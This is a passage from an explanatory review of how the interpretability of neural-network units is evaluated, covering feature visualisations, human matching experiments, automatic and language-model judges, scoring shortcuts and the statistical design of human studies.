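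Unusual sentences add to the confusion. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten Quora sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons. Someone who studied those neurons separately would keep seeing the same sentence and might interpret it differently each time. But such outliers don't fully explain the changing patterns, which remained when the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of sentences.

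Some meanings did hold across collections. The researchers divided each collection's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, but many of the words were like "can", "is" and "was", which a person looking for a topic in ten sentences would hardly notice.

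The study used one model, mostly its last layer, and a single set of activations for each whole sentence. Displays that highlight the individual words that activate a unit may be less misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't test image networks, but their result points to a gap in the experiments with photographs. In those experiments, the reference images and the photographs people judged generally both came from ImageNet. A participant who had picked up a pattern that holds only in ImageNet would still have scored well.

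Synthetic images have an advantage here because researchers don't select them from a dataset. The training data still influence them through the network's weights, and some methods also use photographs or an image generator.

### Clear units and hidden meanings

Readers of a paper usually see the units its researchers chose to show. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Don't trust your eyes*, Kriegeskorte warned that clear units might be exceptions and might not be essential to how a network works. Borowski and colleagues mention a study by Morcos and colleagues that even suggests easily understood units matter less.

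In the matching task, people did only slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But the task couldn't show whether the hand-picked units matter to the network, or whether they also respond to something else at lower activations.

A gallery of clear units can also give a false impression of where a network stores information. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons researchers had been unable to interpret help represent features that people can recognise. A gallery that leaves out such neurons may hide part of how the network represents even those features.

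Researchers can also choose among pictures of the same unit. For one figure, Geirhos and colleagues stopped the search at the step where the image looked best, anywhere from step 6 to step 512, and noted that there is no principled way to choose. They report that later images were similar but had oversaturated colours, so the choice was probably harmless here, but with another unit it could change what a viewer recognises.

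A unit with a clear picture may also be polysemantic, with the picture showing only one of its meanings. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) return to the unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. They argue that it isn't responding to a subtle feature that cats and cars share, because its synthetic images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. A varied set of images can therefore reveal several meanings when those meanings activate the unit about equally.

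When a unit responds to two kinds of object, a small difference in strength is enough to hide one of them. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs of cats, which activate a unit at 10 on average, and 1,000 of cars, which activate it at 8. If the activations in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the nine top photographs will almost certainly all show cats, even though a typical car activates the unit 80% as strongly as a typical cat. A search for the highest activation may also find only cats. Showing more of the top images would help little, but sampling photographs at lower activations would quickly reveal the cars.

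### Treating the picture as a hypothesis

Many researchers who work with visualisations would accept these objections and reply that a picture is only the start of an investigation. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

The most thorough example is the work on units in InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten such units in one layer, concentrating on a unit called 3b:379. Its synthetic images show curves at a particular angle. The researchers asked whether such extreme images represent the unit's normal behaviour, and whether it might respond weakly to something quite different. They checked this in several ways:

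- They sampled photographs at every level of activation. Strongly activating ones contained curves like those in the synthetic images, and weakly activating ones contained curves that were too flat or at a slightly different angle. Photographs near the threshold tended to contain straight lines, and those that pushed the unit furthest below it contained curves facing another way.
- One of the researchers sorted over 800 images by whether they contained a suitable curve, without seeing the activations. The labels matched the activations well when the unit responded strongly.
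- They rotated photographs that activate a unit. As its response faded, the unit for the next angle began to respond.
- They drew curves with different angles, radii and colours. The best ones raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Angular shapes activated the unit more as the researchers made them rounder.

*Curve Circuits* (2021) adds a test that starts from the network's weights instead of pictures. The researchers used the weights to work out how the network detects curves, then built artificial curve units by hand. These responded to drawn curves of various angles and radii much as the real units do.

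The drawings are especially good evidence, because they could easily have contradicted the hypothesis. A plain curve activates 3b:379 strongly, which would be unexpected if 3b:379 detected clocks. Someone who saw only the photographs that most activate it might think it detects clocks, because many of them show clocks.

The checks are less conclusive about weak activations. Cammarata and colleagues estimated how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average output, which depends on how strongly and how often the images activate it. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%, and the rest came from images in which the labeller had seen no suitable curve.

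The researchers attributed this to labelling errors and noisy images. They visualised which activations in the previous layer had activated the unit, found faint curves in many of these images, and concluded that the unit sometimes detects curves better than people do. They may be right, but this argument makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because when people see no curve in an image, they can be said to have missed it. The method also multiplies the previous layer's activations by the unit's own weights, which favour curves, so it might bring out curve-like shapes in almost any image. Applying it to images that don't activate the unit would help test this.

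For 3b:379, these checks largely remove the worry that synthetic images take an unusual path, because the hypothesis also predicts the unit's response to photographs and drawings. Sampling at every level of activation deals with the problem of units A and B, at least for the kinds of image in the dataset. The drawings make it unlikely that the unit's apparent meaning is an accident of one set of photographs. The unit could still have a second meaning, but *Zoom In* argues that it would have to be rare or activate the unit only weakly.

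Knowing that a unit detects curves isn't enough to predict its activation exactly. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

The checks don't correct for the selection of clear units. Cammarata and colleagues chose curves partly because curves are easy to draw, unlike most things that later layers respond to. They expected to spend a week on this family of units but spent months, so nobody is likely to examine every unit in a network this way.

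They reply that so much work is usually unnecessary, because they understood the basics of the curve units at first glance and can usually do the same with other families. But one of their own examples shows how a first glance can go wrong. A unit in a later layer, 4a:406, appears to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds confusingly at two other angles. Photographs from the dataset showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. To find out how common such mistakes are, researchers would have to record their first guess for each unit in a random sample and count how many guesses pass the checks.

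## Can a program stand in for the human judges?

Programs can do part of the human judges' work. A program that compares images can reproduce people's scores on the matching task and cover far more units than any study with people. However, it may get its score through the same shortcuts people use. Some models also predict activations better than people do, so their success doesn't show that a person would succeed.

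Cost is the main reason to want such a program. Testing all 7,000 units of GoogLeNet on people would take over 200,000 responses and cost the 25,000 dollars mentioned earlier. Some sparse autoencoders have a million directions, which would cost about 3.6 million dollars to test at the same price per unit.

Doshi-Velez and Kim would want experiments with people to validate a program before it replaces human judges, but few of the programs below have much evidence from such experiments.

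### Overlap with a list of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored units without showing anyone a picture of them. They used photographs in which people had already labelled objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. For each unit, the program finds the areas where the unit is strongly active and compares them with the areas that carry a given label:

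overlap = area in both / area in either

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, the label "dog" covers 300, and 80 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 320 pixels, so the overlap is 80 / 320 = 0.25. The label with the highest overlap becomes the unit's description.

A longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that single units are significantly more interpretable than arbitrary directions in the same layer. This is compatible with Colin and colleagues' finding that people do better with directions than with neurons, because an algorithm chose the directions they tested, so those directions were not arbitrary.

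But a unit can be easy to understand and still overlap poorly with every concept on the list. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes and the list contains only "dog", 20 pixels of eye inside 400 pixels of dog give an overlap of 0.05. In the occlusion task, people did well on a unit that apparently responded to yellow and black together. A list with separate entries for the two colours would describe that unit badly.

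A high overlap can also mislead, since the label "cloud" may fit well even if the unit responds to fluffiness. A correct label shows only that a suitable word exists, and someone looking at the unit's top photographs might never think of it.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, add a test that can detect wrong labels. They give the label to an image generator and check how often the resulting pictures strongly activate the unit. For one neuron in the network ResNet-18, the photographs that activated it most had suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron's activation rate was 0.26 for pictures generated from the first label and 0.98 for those from the second.

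Generating images from a label and checking whether they activate the neuron is a useful way to reject wrong labels, but passing is weaker evidence that a label is right. A generator asked for a curly coat will probably draw a whole dog, so the label "curly coat" might pass even if the neuron responds to dogs' faces. Across a layer of ResNet-50, images generated from the labels of Ji and colleagues' method activated the matching neurons 86% of the time, against 45% for Network Dissection. The comparison may be biased towards the new method, which uses the same test to remove labels that don't fit.

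### Simulating the choice

Another approach is to have a program do the matching task. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* describes a simple version, and gives the 12,000-dollar cost of Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 experiment as one reason for wanting it. The program takes three steps:

1. Measure how similar each of the two query images is to every strongly activating reference image.
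2. Keep only the highest similarity for each query image.
3. Choose the query image with the higher value.

Suppose there are three references. One query image has similarities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 to them, and the other has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The program compares the highest similarities, 0.8 and 0.6, and chooses the first image. If it compared the averages, 0.50 and 0.53, it would choose the second. The result therefore depends on how one combines the similarities as well as how one measures them. The share of trials that the program gets right replaces the human score.

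The machine interpretability score works on the same principle. It uses the perceptual similarity between query and reference images to simulate a human judge's choice. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, present it as the first method that can measure the interpretability of single units in image networks at scale.

Such a choice doesn't have to be all or nothing. If d is the difference between the two images' similarities to the references, a standard way to turn it into a probability is

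p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd))

where α sets how quickly a difference in similarity leads to a firm choice. When d is 0, p is 0.5, which is a pure guess. With α = 10 and d = 0.2, p is 0.88. Averaging these probabilities over many trials distinguishes a unit with clear-cut trials from one where the program is only just right each time.

The machine score correlates well with existing human scores. Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a set of interactive plots that accompanies the paper, reports that the score reproduces the ranking of networks from the 2023 experiment. That ranking is fairly easy to reproduce, because the experiment covered only nine networks and averaging over many units hides mistakes about individual ones. A workshop abstract with the same title mentions a stronger check, an interventional study with people that tested the score's predictions.

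This is good evidence that the program can predict people's scores on the matching task. It also strengthens the suspicion that people can do the task just by judging which images look alike, since that is all the program does.

The program can also copy other shortcuts that people take. If it compares the query images with both sets of references, it can rule out the query image that resembles the weakly activating references, as people sometimes do. Removing this ability might make the program agree less well with the human data, because the people who produced the data could rule out images too.

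Some problems with the task affect people and programs equally. A program that draws its trials from the top of the ranking would give an excellent score to the imaginary unit that responds to cats and slightly less strongly to cars, because none of the trials would include a car.

This matters more once researchers try to raise the score as well as measure it. The 2024 paper opens with the claim that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". If developers trained networks to raise the score, they could succeed by making each unit's top photographs look alike, without making the unit any more predictable further down the ranking.

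### A language model as the judge

A model that accepts both images and text can use more than visual similarity. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra an explanation of one direction in an image network and two new photographs. The model predicted which photograph activates the direction more.

The researchers deliberately made the pairs difficult. The two photographs had to be more similar overall than 99% of random pairs, but one had to activate the direction at most 15% as strongly as the other. In a dataset of birds, the similarity requirement tends to rule out pairs that differ in some obvious way unrelated to the direction. They tested 1,000 directions with five pairs each, for four datasets and two networks (DINOv3 and SigLIP 2).

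The image explanations combined up to three ingredients: photographs that activate the direction strongly, with the active areas coloured in; photographs that activate it weakly; and altered versions of the strongly activating photographs. To make an altered version, the researchers changed the activations of the relevant patches:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

Here h is a patch's list of activations, w is the direction, z is how active the direction is in that patch, and γ is the factor that multiplies z. Setting γ to 0 removes the direction, and setting it to 4 makes it four times as strong. Another network then turns the altered activations back into an image. Judging by the ordinary photographs, one direction could have represented pale tail feathers, but also the position of the tail or a bird in flight. In the altered images, the tail became whiter as the activation rose.

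The text explanation was a single sentence that GPT-5.6-Terra wrote after seeing the strongly activating photographs. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for DINOv3 and the average over all eight combinations of dataset and network, calculated from the paper's results.

| Explanation | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
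| Text | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 | 63.6 |
| Strong | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Strong and altered | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 | 67.5 |
| Strong and weak | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
| Strong, weak and altered | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 72.7 |

Adding weakly activating photographs raised the score most, by about five percentage points. Borowski and colleagues found that such images also help people. Adding altered images to both kinds of photograph raised the score in seven of the eight combinations, but only by about one point on average. Even the best average, 72.7%, falls to 45% after correcting for guessing.

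The gain may be small partly because the altered images are imperfect. When the researchers fed them back into the network, the direction's activation moved the intended way only 64% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. So an image meant to show more of something often doesn't activate the direction more.

In a smaller test with 1,000 pairs of bird photographs, Gu and colleagues also had the model write a sentence about each kind of image explanation and then make its predictions from that sentence alone.

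| Basis of the explanation | Prediction from the sentence | Prediction from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Strong and altered | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Strong and weak | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| Strong, weak and altered | 67.1% | 72.9% |

With both strong and weak photographs available, the altered images raised the score from 69.4% to 72.9% when the model could look at them, but made no difference to the sentences. Gu and colleagues suggest that a short sentence can't hold all the information in the images. Alternatively, the model may match details of the images without forming an idea it could put into words, as people can in the matching task.

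They also scored the sentences on two older measures, CLIP's estimate of their similarity to the images and the overlap between the areas they describe and the active areas. Similarity stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 for all four kinds, and overlap between 0.232 and 0.248. The researchers conclude that these measures are too coarse for fine distinctions. This is plausible, but they contrast these nearly constant scores with the large differences between image explanations. The sentences differed by only about four points in how well they supported predictions, so the older measures had less to detect.

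No people took part in the benchmark, so it can't show which explanation would help a person most. GPT-5.6-Terra may have far more information than most people about the markings that distinguish similar birds, and it can compare dozens of images without tiring. Watching a tail turn white might also help a person more than it helped the model.

### How closely do models agree with people?

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compares a model with people directly, in the experiment on bare branches and water. It adapts a procedure from language models:

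1. Divide each photograph into 16 squares and have a captioning model describe every square in words.
2. Show a language model the captions and activations for five strongly activating photographs, and ask what the direction responds to.
3. Give it this explanation and the captions for ten more photographs, five strongly activating and five random, and have it predict the activation of every square.
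4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

The analysis kept 16 of the 21 participants, who saw the photographs themselves, not captions. The model still did better on both directions:

| Direction | Model | People, average ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 ± 0.15 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 ± 0.31 |

The paper presents this as support for the automatic method. But the model's score would overestimate how well people do, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know what people understand. The large spread for water also means some people did far worse than average.

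The researchers then checked whether the model and the people did well on the same photographs. The correlation was 0.62, but the 95% interval was wide (0.13 to 0.87) because they used only 14 photographs, leaving out the six in which the direction was not active at all. The result suggests that people and the model do worse on similar photographs. But an automatic score should above all predict which directions people will understand, and an experiment with only two directions can hardly test that.

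In Zhou and colleagues' pilot study, people and two AI models rated the clarity of generated images. The people and both models gave the highest scores to the same visualisation method. AI ratings therefore look useful for choosing between methods that differ clearly, although they share the weaknesses of human ratings.

Automatic measures also disagree with one another. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* applied its procedure to 27 combinations of sparse autoencoder, network and dataset, and compared the results with several other measures. One of these, the monosemanticity score, is high when the photographs that activate a direction are similar to one another. This score was not clearly related to the language model's score.

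The two measures even gave opposite results on whether directions are clearer than single neurons. In the last layer of DINOv2, neurons had the higher monosemanticity score (0.060 against 0.050), but the language model predicted activations better for directions (0.35 against 0.28). Colin and colleagues' experiments with people, on a different network, also favoured directions.

### High scores without the explanation

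A model's predictions can be accurate for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this problem in tests of directions in language models. In one common test, a language model reads an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

The website Neuronpedia stores many such tests. Its passages are 17 tokens long, and when a passage activates the direction, the activation nearly always peaks at the ninth token. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked therefore does extremely well. For 500 random directions it scored 97.9%, against 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations. (Both figures average the accuracy on passages that activate the direction and passages that don't.)

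The website doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software. If the marks in the non-activating passages had been random, the rule would have scored 88.0% and would no longer have been clearly ahead. The language models also showed little sign of using the shortcut, rarely following it in the few cases where it would have led them to a wrong answer. The result shows that a high score on these tests needn't reflect a good explanation, but it doesn't show that the published scores are wrong.

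The procedure for image networks may have a similar weakness, because it mixes strongly activating photographs with random ones. Suppose the four squares of one photograph have activations of 6, 6, 2 and 2, and the four squares of a random photograph all have 0. A model that predicts 1 for every square of the first photograph and 0 for every square of the second reaches a correlation of 0.82 with the actual activations, even though its predictions don't distinguish the squares at 6 from the squares at 2.

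As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions, and the average correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.01. So the score depends on the captions, but this control doesn't measure how much the explanation adds. Giving the model the explanation of a different direction would test that. Chen did this on passages without the shortcut, and one commercial model's correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.01, which is much better evidence that the model used the explanation.

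### Inputs that should activate a unit but don't

Programs can also run tests that the human experiments omitted. Someone who sees ten passages about watermelons that activate a direction will expect it to be active whenever a text mentions watermelons. The matching task can't test this expectation, because it selects inputs by how strongly they activate the unit and doesn't search for inputs that resemble the references but leave the unit inactive.

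In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test this for language models. They collect 15 passages that activate a direction, have GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them, and count how many of the new texts activate the direction. If seven do, the direction's sensitivity is 0.7. They give GPT-4.1-mini the passages without a description of the direction, because a vague description could lead to unsuitable texts and make the direction seem less sensitive than it is.

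Most directions had high sensitivity, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. The interpretability score alone does not identify these directions. Average sensitivity fell as sparse autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 directions to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These figures exclude many directions, including rare ones and those that need a long context, and may not hold for them.

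A low score could simply mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare individual texts with passages that activated a direction, without telling them where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the direction to be indistinguishable from the passages, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

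It is sensible to have a program test thousands of directions and people check the step most likely to go wrong, but this method can't show why a direction stays inactive. The direction may fail to activate for some watermelons at random, or it may respond to something narrower that all the passages share and the raters didn't notice. In both cases, someone who relied on the passages would wrongly expect the direction to be active.

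## How should a study be designed so that its answer can be trusted?

Researchers should write down their claim, their comparison and their rules for discarding answers before they collect any data. They should also test enough people to detect the smallest difference that matters. Detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 150 people per group, three times as many as in the 2021 occlusion study.

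The design below tests whether adding synthetic images to natural examples helps people predict a unit's response. The earlier experiments left this question open, and the answer would matter in practice because researchers often look at both together.

### Fixing the claim and the groups

The claim that adding synthetic images helps is too vague to test, because it doesn't say whether they replace photographs or are shown alongside them. In the mixed display of the occlusion study, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced four of the nine photographs with synthetic images, so the loss of photographs could have cancelled out any benefit from the synthetic images. If a study instead added four synthetic images to all nine photographs, any improvement could come from showing more images, because people in the 2020 experiment did better with more references of either kind.

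A fairer test gives both groups the same nine photographs, then gives one group four more photographs and the other four synthetic images. Everyone then chooses which of two new photographs activates a unit more strongly. The claim to test is then that the group with synthetic images will be right more often.

A third group sees no references, which shows how often people can find the answer from the two new photographs alone. The control with uninformative images suggested that people use weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer, so no group sees them.

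Publishing the claim in advance stops researchers from picking a favourable result afterwards. Suppose they record accuracy, confidence and response time for three groups and nine layers. They could make 81 comparisons between pairs of groups, and about four would be significant by chance even if the displays made no difference.

### Choosing units and photographs

Researchers should pick units at random, choosing the layer first, so that they can't favour units with attractive pictures. All groups should then answer questions about the same units and the same pairs of photographs. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) compared three methods that describe neurons with logical formulas such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". The neurons weren't hand-picked, but people judged each method on a different set of 20 neurons per network, so a method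 could have scored well because its neurons happened to be easy.

Adding units is usually better than collecting more answers about each one. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports this from a pilot with 80 directions and ten trials for each. If, for example, the benefit of synthetic images varied between units with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a study with 18 units, like the occlusion study, would have a standard error of 10 / √18 = 2.4 points in the average benefit from the choice of units alone, however many people took part. With 200 units, this would fall to 0.7 points.

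The pairs of photographs should come from the whole range of activations. Otherwise the study can't show that a unit that responds strongly to cats also responds, somewhat less strongly, to cars. In tests of language models, the research group EleutherAI similarly draws passages from different tenths of a direction's activation distribution and adds random passages that don't activate it.

If a unit barely responds to most photographs, dividing them into ten equal-sized groups by activation would leave most groups with near-zero activations, and people would often have to choose between two photographs whose activations hardly differ. The researchers could instead divide the range from the lowest to the highest activation into ten equal steps and draw the two photographs from different steps. They should report accuracy separately for pairs with large and small gaps in activation, because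 if everyone scores close to 50% on the small-gap pairs, those pairs can't show which display is better.

Participants might also choose whichever photograph shows the same kind of object as the references. Zimmermann and colleagues checked how often the references shared an ImageNet label with the photograph in question, and found little overlap. Using several sets of photographs per unit, as they did, keeps a unit's score from depending too much on one odd photograph.

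### One display per person, or both?

In the 2020 lab experiment, each participant saw both kinds of reference. For the online repeat, Zimmermann and colleagues showed each participant only one kind because they thought this suited a short online experiment better. They did the same in the occlusion study so that other researchers could later add new kinds of display without repeating the old trials.

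Each participant should see only one display if what they learn from it could help them with the next. Someone who has seen photographs of dog snouts will find it easier to recognise a snout in a synthetic image of the same unit. In the occlusion study, the two first authors did the task without references first and with the mixed and blurred ones last, so any improvement in the later conditions could have come from familiarity.

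Showing everyone both displays lets researchers compare people with themselves, which is a big advantage. If the researchers use different units for the two displays and vary the order, little knowledge of particular units should carry over. But people may still carry over a general strategy, such as looking for textures rather than objects. For a first study with crowd workers, who are easy to recruit, showing each person only one display is safer.

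### Whose answers to discard

Some crowd workers click at random, which pulls every group's average score towards 50% and hides real differences. Researchers can exclude these workers, but if they choose the exclusion rule after seeing the scores, they can pick one that produces a difference.

Rules for excluding participants can bias the results even if the researchers fix them in advance. In the occlusion study, only people with references had to pass a practice block. If synthetic images made such a block harder, more of the people shown them would fail. Those who remained would be more able than average, and the group's score would be too high.

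Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same instructions, practice trials and attention checks before randomly assigning those who pass to groups. Later exclusions, for example for finishing impossibly fast, should follow the same rule in every group. Researchers can also report the result with nobody excluded, to show how much it depends on the exclusion rules.

### How many people?

The following calculation does not come from any of the studies. Suppose that people get 62% right with photographs alone and 67% with synthetic images added. The researchers want 80% power, which means that if this difference is real, four out of five such studies would find it significant at the usual 5% level. For independent trials, each group needs

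n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With scores of 0.67 and 0.62, n is 7.84 · 0.4567 / 0.0025, or about 1,430 trials.

Trials by the same person are not independent, though, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person does m trials and any two of their answers have correlation r, the researchers need 1 + (m − 1)r times as many trials. With 18 trials per person and an assumed correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1 + 17 · 0.05 = 1.85. Each group then needs about 2,650 trials, or 147 people.

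| Difference to detect | Independent trials per group | People per group, with 18 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 62% against 65% | 4,040 | 415 |
| 62% against 67% | 1,430 | 147 |
| 62% against 72% | 340 | 35 |

The assumed correlation is consistent with the occlusion study. Each group in that study had 900 trials, so the uncertainty would be about ±3 points (two standard errors) if the trials were independent. The paper reports ±3 to ±5 points, which fits correlations from about 0 to 0.09.

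Asking each person more questions adds less and less information. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, those answers can never provide more information than 1 / 0.05 = 20 independent trials in a comparison between groups, however many questions the person answers. This calculation leaves out differences between units, so a study needs somewhat more people, as well as many units, to generalise to a whole network.

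Money is not the main obstacle. Zimmermann and colleagues paid participants $1.95 each if they had references and $0.70 if they did not. At those rates, three groups of 147 would cost about $680, before fees and replacements for excluded participants.

### What a non-significant difference can show

Under the same assumptions, the occlusion study, with 50 people per group, had only about a 37% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two displays. The difference would have had to be about eight and a half points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Zimmermann and colleagues used a power analysis to choose 130 people per group for the online repeat of the matching task, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the lab.

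The occlusion study's non-significant differences don't show that the displays are equally good. If one group's score is uncertain by 4 points and the other's by 3, the difference is uncertain by √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, so two groups with nearly equal scores could really differ by about five points in either direction. A difference that size would matter, because all the references together raised scores by only about seven points.

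However, the result rules out large differences, because a 19-point advantage for photographs, like the one in the online matching task, would almost certainly have shown up.

To make a null result informative, researchers can say beforehand which difference would be too small to matter. With 147 people per group, the 95% interval around the difference would extend about 3.5 points either way. If the two groups scored the same, the researchers could conclude that synthetic images don't add five points, rather than only report that they found no benefit.

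### Looking beyond the top photographs

The choice of photographs matters just as much in studies of text explanations. These studies often show people the photographs that activate a neuron most and ask whether a description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this method ignores weaker activations and doesn't test whether other inputs that fit the description activate the neuron.

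Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on two photographs of dogs and 0 on eight other photographs, four showing other animals and four showing no animals. The labels "dog" and "animal" both fit the top two photographs. Across all ten, the neuron's activation has a correlation of 1 with whether the photograph shows a dog, but 0.41 with whether it shows an animal.

Calculating this correlation requires many labels. A worker labels 15 photographs for 6 cents, including fees, so having three people check 50,000 photographs for one description costs 600 dollars. A small random sample is cheaper but may contain no relevant photographs. If 50 of the 50,000 photographs show a ground beetle, a random sample of 90 has about a 9% chance of including one.

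Oikarinen and colleagues therefore select more of the photographs that are likely to affect the correlation. These are mainly photographs that activate the neuron strongly and that SigLIP, a network that matches images with text, thinks fit the description. They then correct for the uneven selection by giving each photograph the weight

weight = chance of selection in a random sample / actual chance of selection

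For example, if beetles make up 1% of the dataset but half of the sample, each beetle photograph gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and every other photograph gets 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The sample contains many beetles to learn from, but they make up only 1% of the total weight.

Workers also make mistakes, which matter most for rare things. If a beetle appears in one photograph in 100 and workers are wrong 13% of the time, most of the photographs they mark will not show a beetle. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to combine the answers with a starting estimate:

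odds after the answers = odds before × (0.87 / 0.13)^(yes answers − no answers)

If SigLIP's starting estimate is 1% and two workers say yes, the probability of a beetle rises to only 31%, whereas a majority vote would treat the beetle as certain. If the starting estimate were 50%, the same two answers would raise the probability to 98%.

The researchers estimated that their way of selecting photographs cut the cost about 30-fold and that their way of pooling answers cut it another fivefold. They tested five methods of describing neurons on 100 neurons in each of two networks, for a total of 1,000 descriptions. With 90 photographs and two workers per description, the test cost $720. Random samples and ordinary pooling would have cost 150 times as much, or $108,000, for the same accuracy.

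The estimate of these savings was too optimistic. The revised version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), puts the workers' error rate at 23% instead of 13%. The 13% figure came from only five neurons, which the researchers had chosen for their clear meanings, such as "lizard". The new study used 180 photographs and three workers per description and cost 2,160 dollars, against about 90,000 without the two techniques. That is still a 40-fold saving, but the revision shows that a sample-size calculation depends heavily on the pilot study behind it.

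In both versions the best method was Linear Explanations, which tries to fit a neuron's whole range of activations. Two recent methods that use language models and concentrate on the top photographs did no better than simpler ones. But the winning version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to find its descriptions, so SigLIP's starting estimates could favour it. The 2025 results give some reason to suspect this. On the vision transformer, the method led the runner-up by 0.028 when every photograph had the same starting estimate, and by 0.052 with SigLIP's estimates. Using the same starting estimate for every photograph gives the fairer comparison.

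The best descriptions reached a correlation of only about 0.2. This correlation measures how well the words fit the neuron, not what a person understands, because the workers only marked which photographs contained a given thing and didn't have to predict activations.

### Who should take part?

Participants should resemble the people the claim is about. La Rosa and Gilpin write that explanations of neurons are meant for researchers or developers who build or analyse the network. Yet they recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, from a group with proven skills in AI evaluation tasks. They explain that experts in the field are very few and would take a long time to recruit, and that a small group would make significant results hard to obtain.

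La Rosa and Gilpin's results show why this choice can matter. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how many of the concepts in a description had the right level of detail. For a network that distinguishes bird species, one method included "bird" in every description, even when the visible parts of the photographs were heads or wings. It still scored 3.22, almost the same as the 3.27 for their more specific method.

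La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that inexperienced people find it hard to give a low score to the description "bird" for a set of bird photographs. They also point out that a description with a single concept forces people to choose between "none" and "all". Both explanations are plausible, but they conveniently excuse a result that didn't favour the new method. We can't tell whether experts would have been stricter without having a group of them answer the same questions.

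One group of researchers considered having people rank three methods' descriptions of the same neuron, but rejected this because one method used a different set of photographs, so its descriptions would have looked wrong throughout. They also rejected asking for an overall grade, because non-experts would have needed so many examples that the examples might have biased them. They conclude that computed measures should remain the main way to evaluate such explanations.

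A prediction task avoids some of these difficulties, because each answer is right or wrong and participants needn't know what a neuron is. Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for testing whether synthetic images give an attentive person useful information. Specialist topics are harder for them. Oikarinen and colleagues told workers to look up unfamiliar terms such as "ground beetle", but they warn that workers may still favour simple descriptions over ones that need expert knowledge.

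To test whether synthetic images help engineers, a study has to include engineers. Because they are hard to recruit, each should see both displays, with different units for each display. Under the assumptions used above, this design needs about 2,700 trials, or 109 from each of 25 engineers. That figure assumes that synthetic images help every engineer equally. If some benefit much more than others, 25 people may be too few to draw conclusions about engineers in general.
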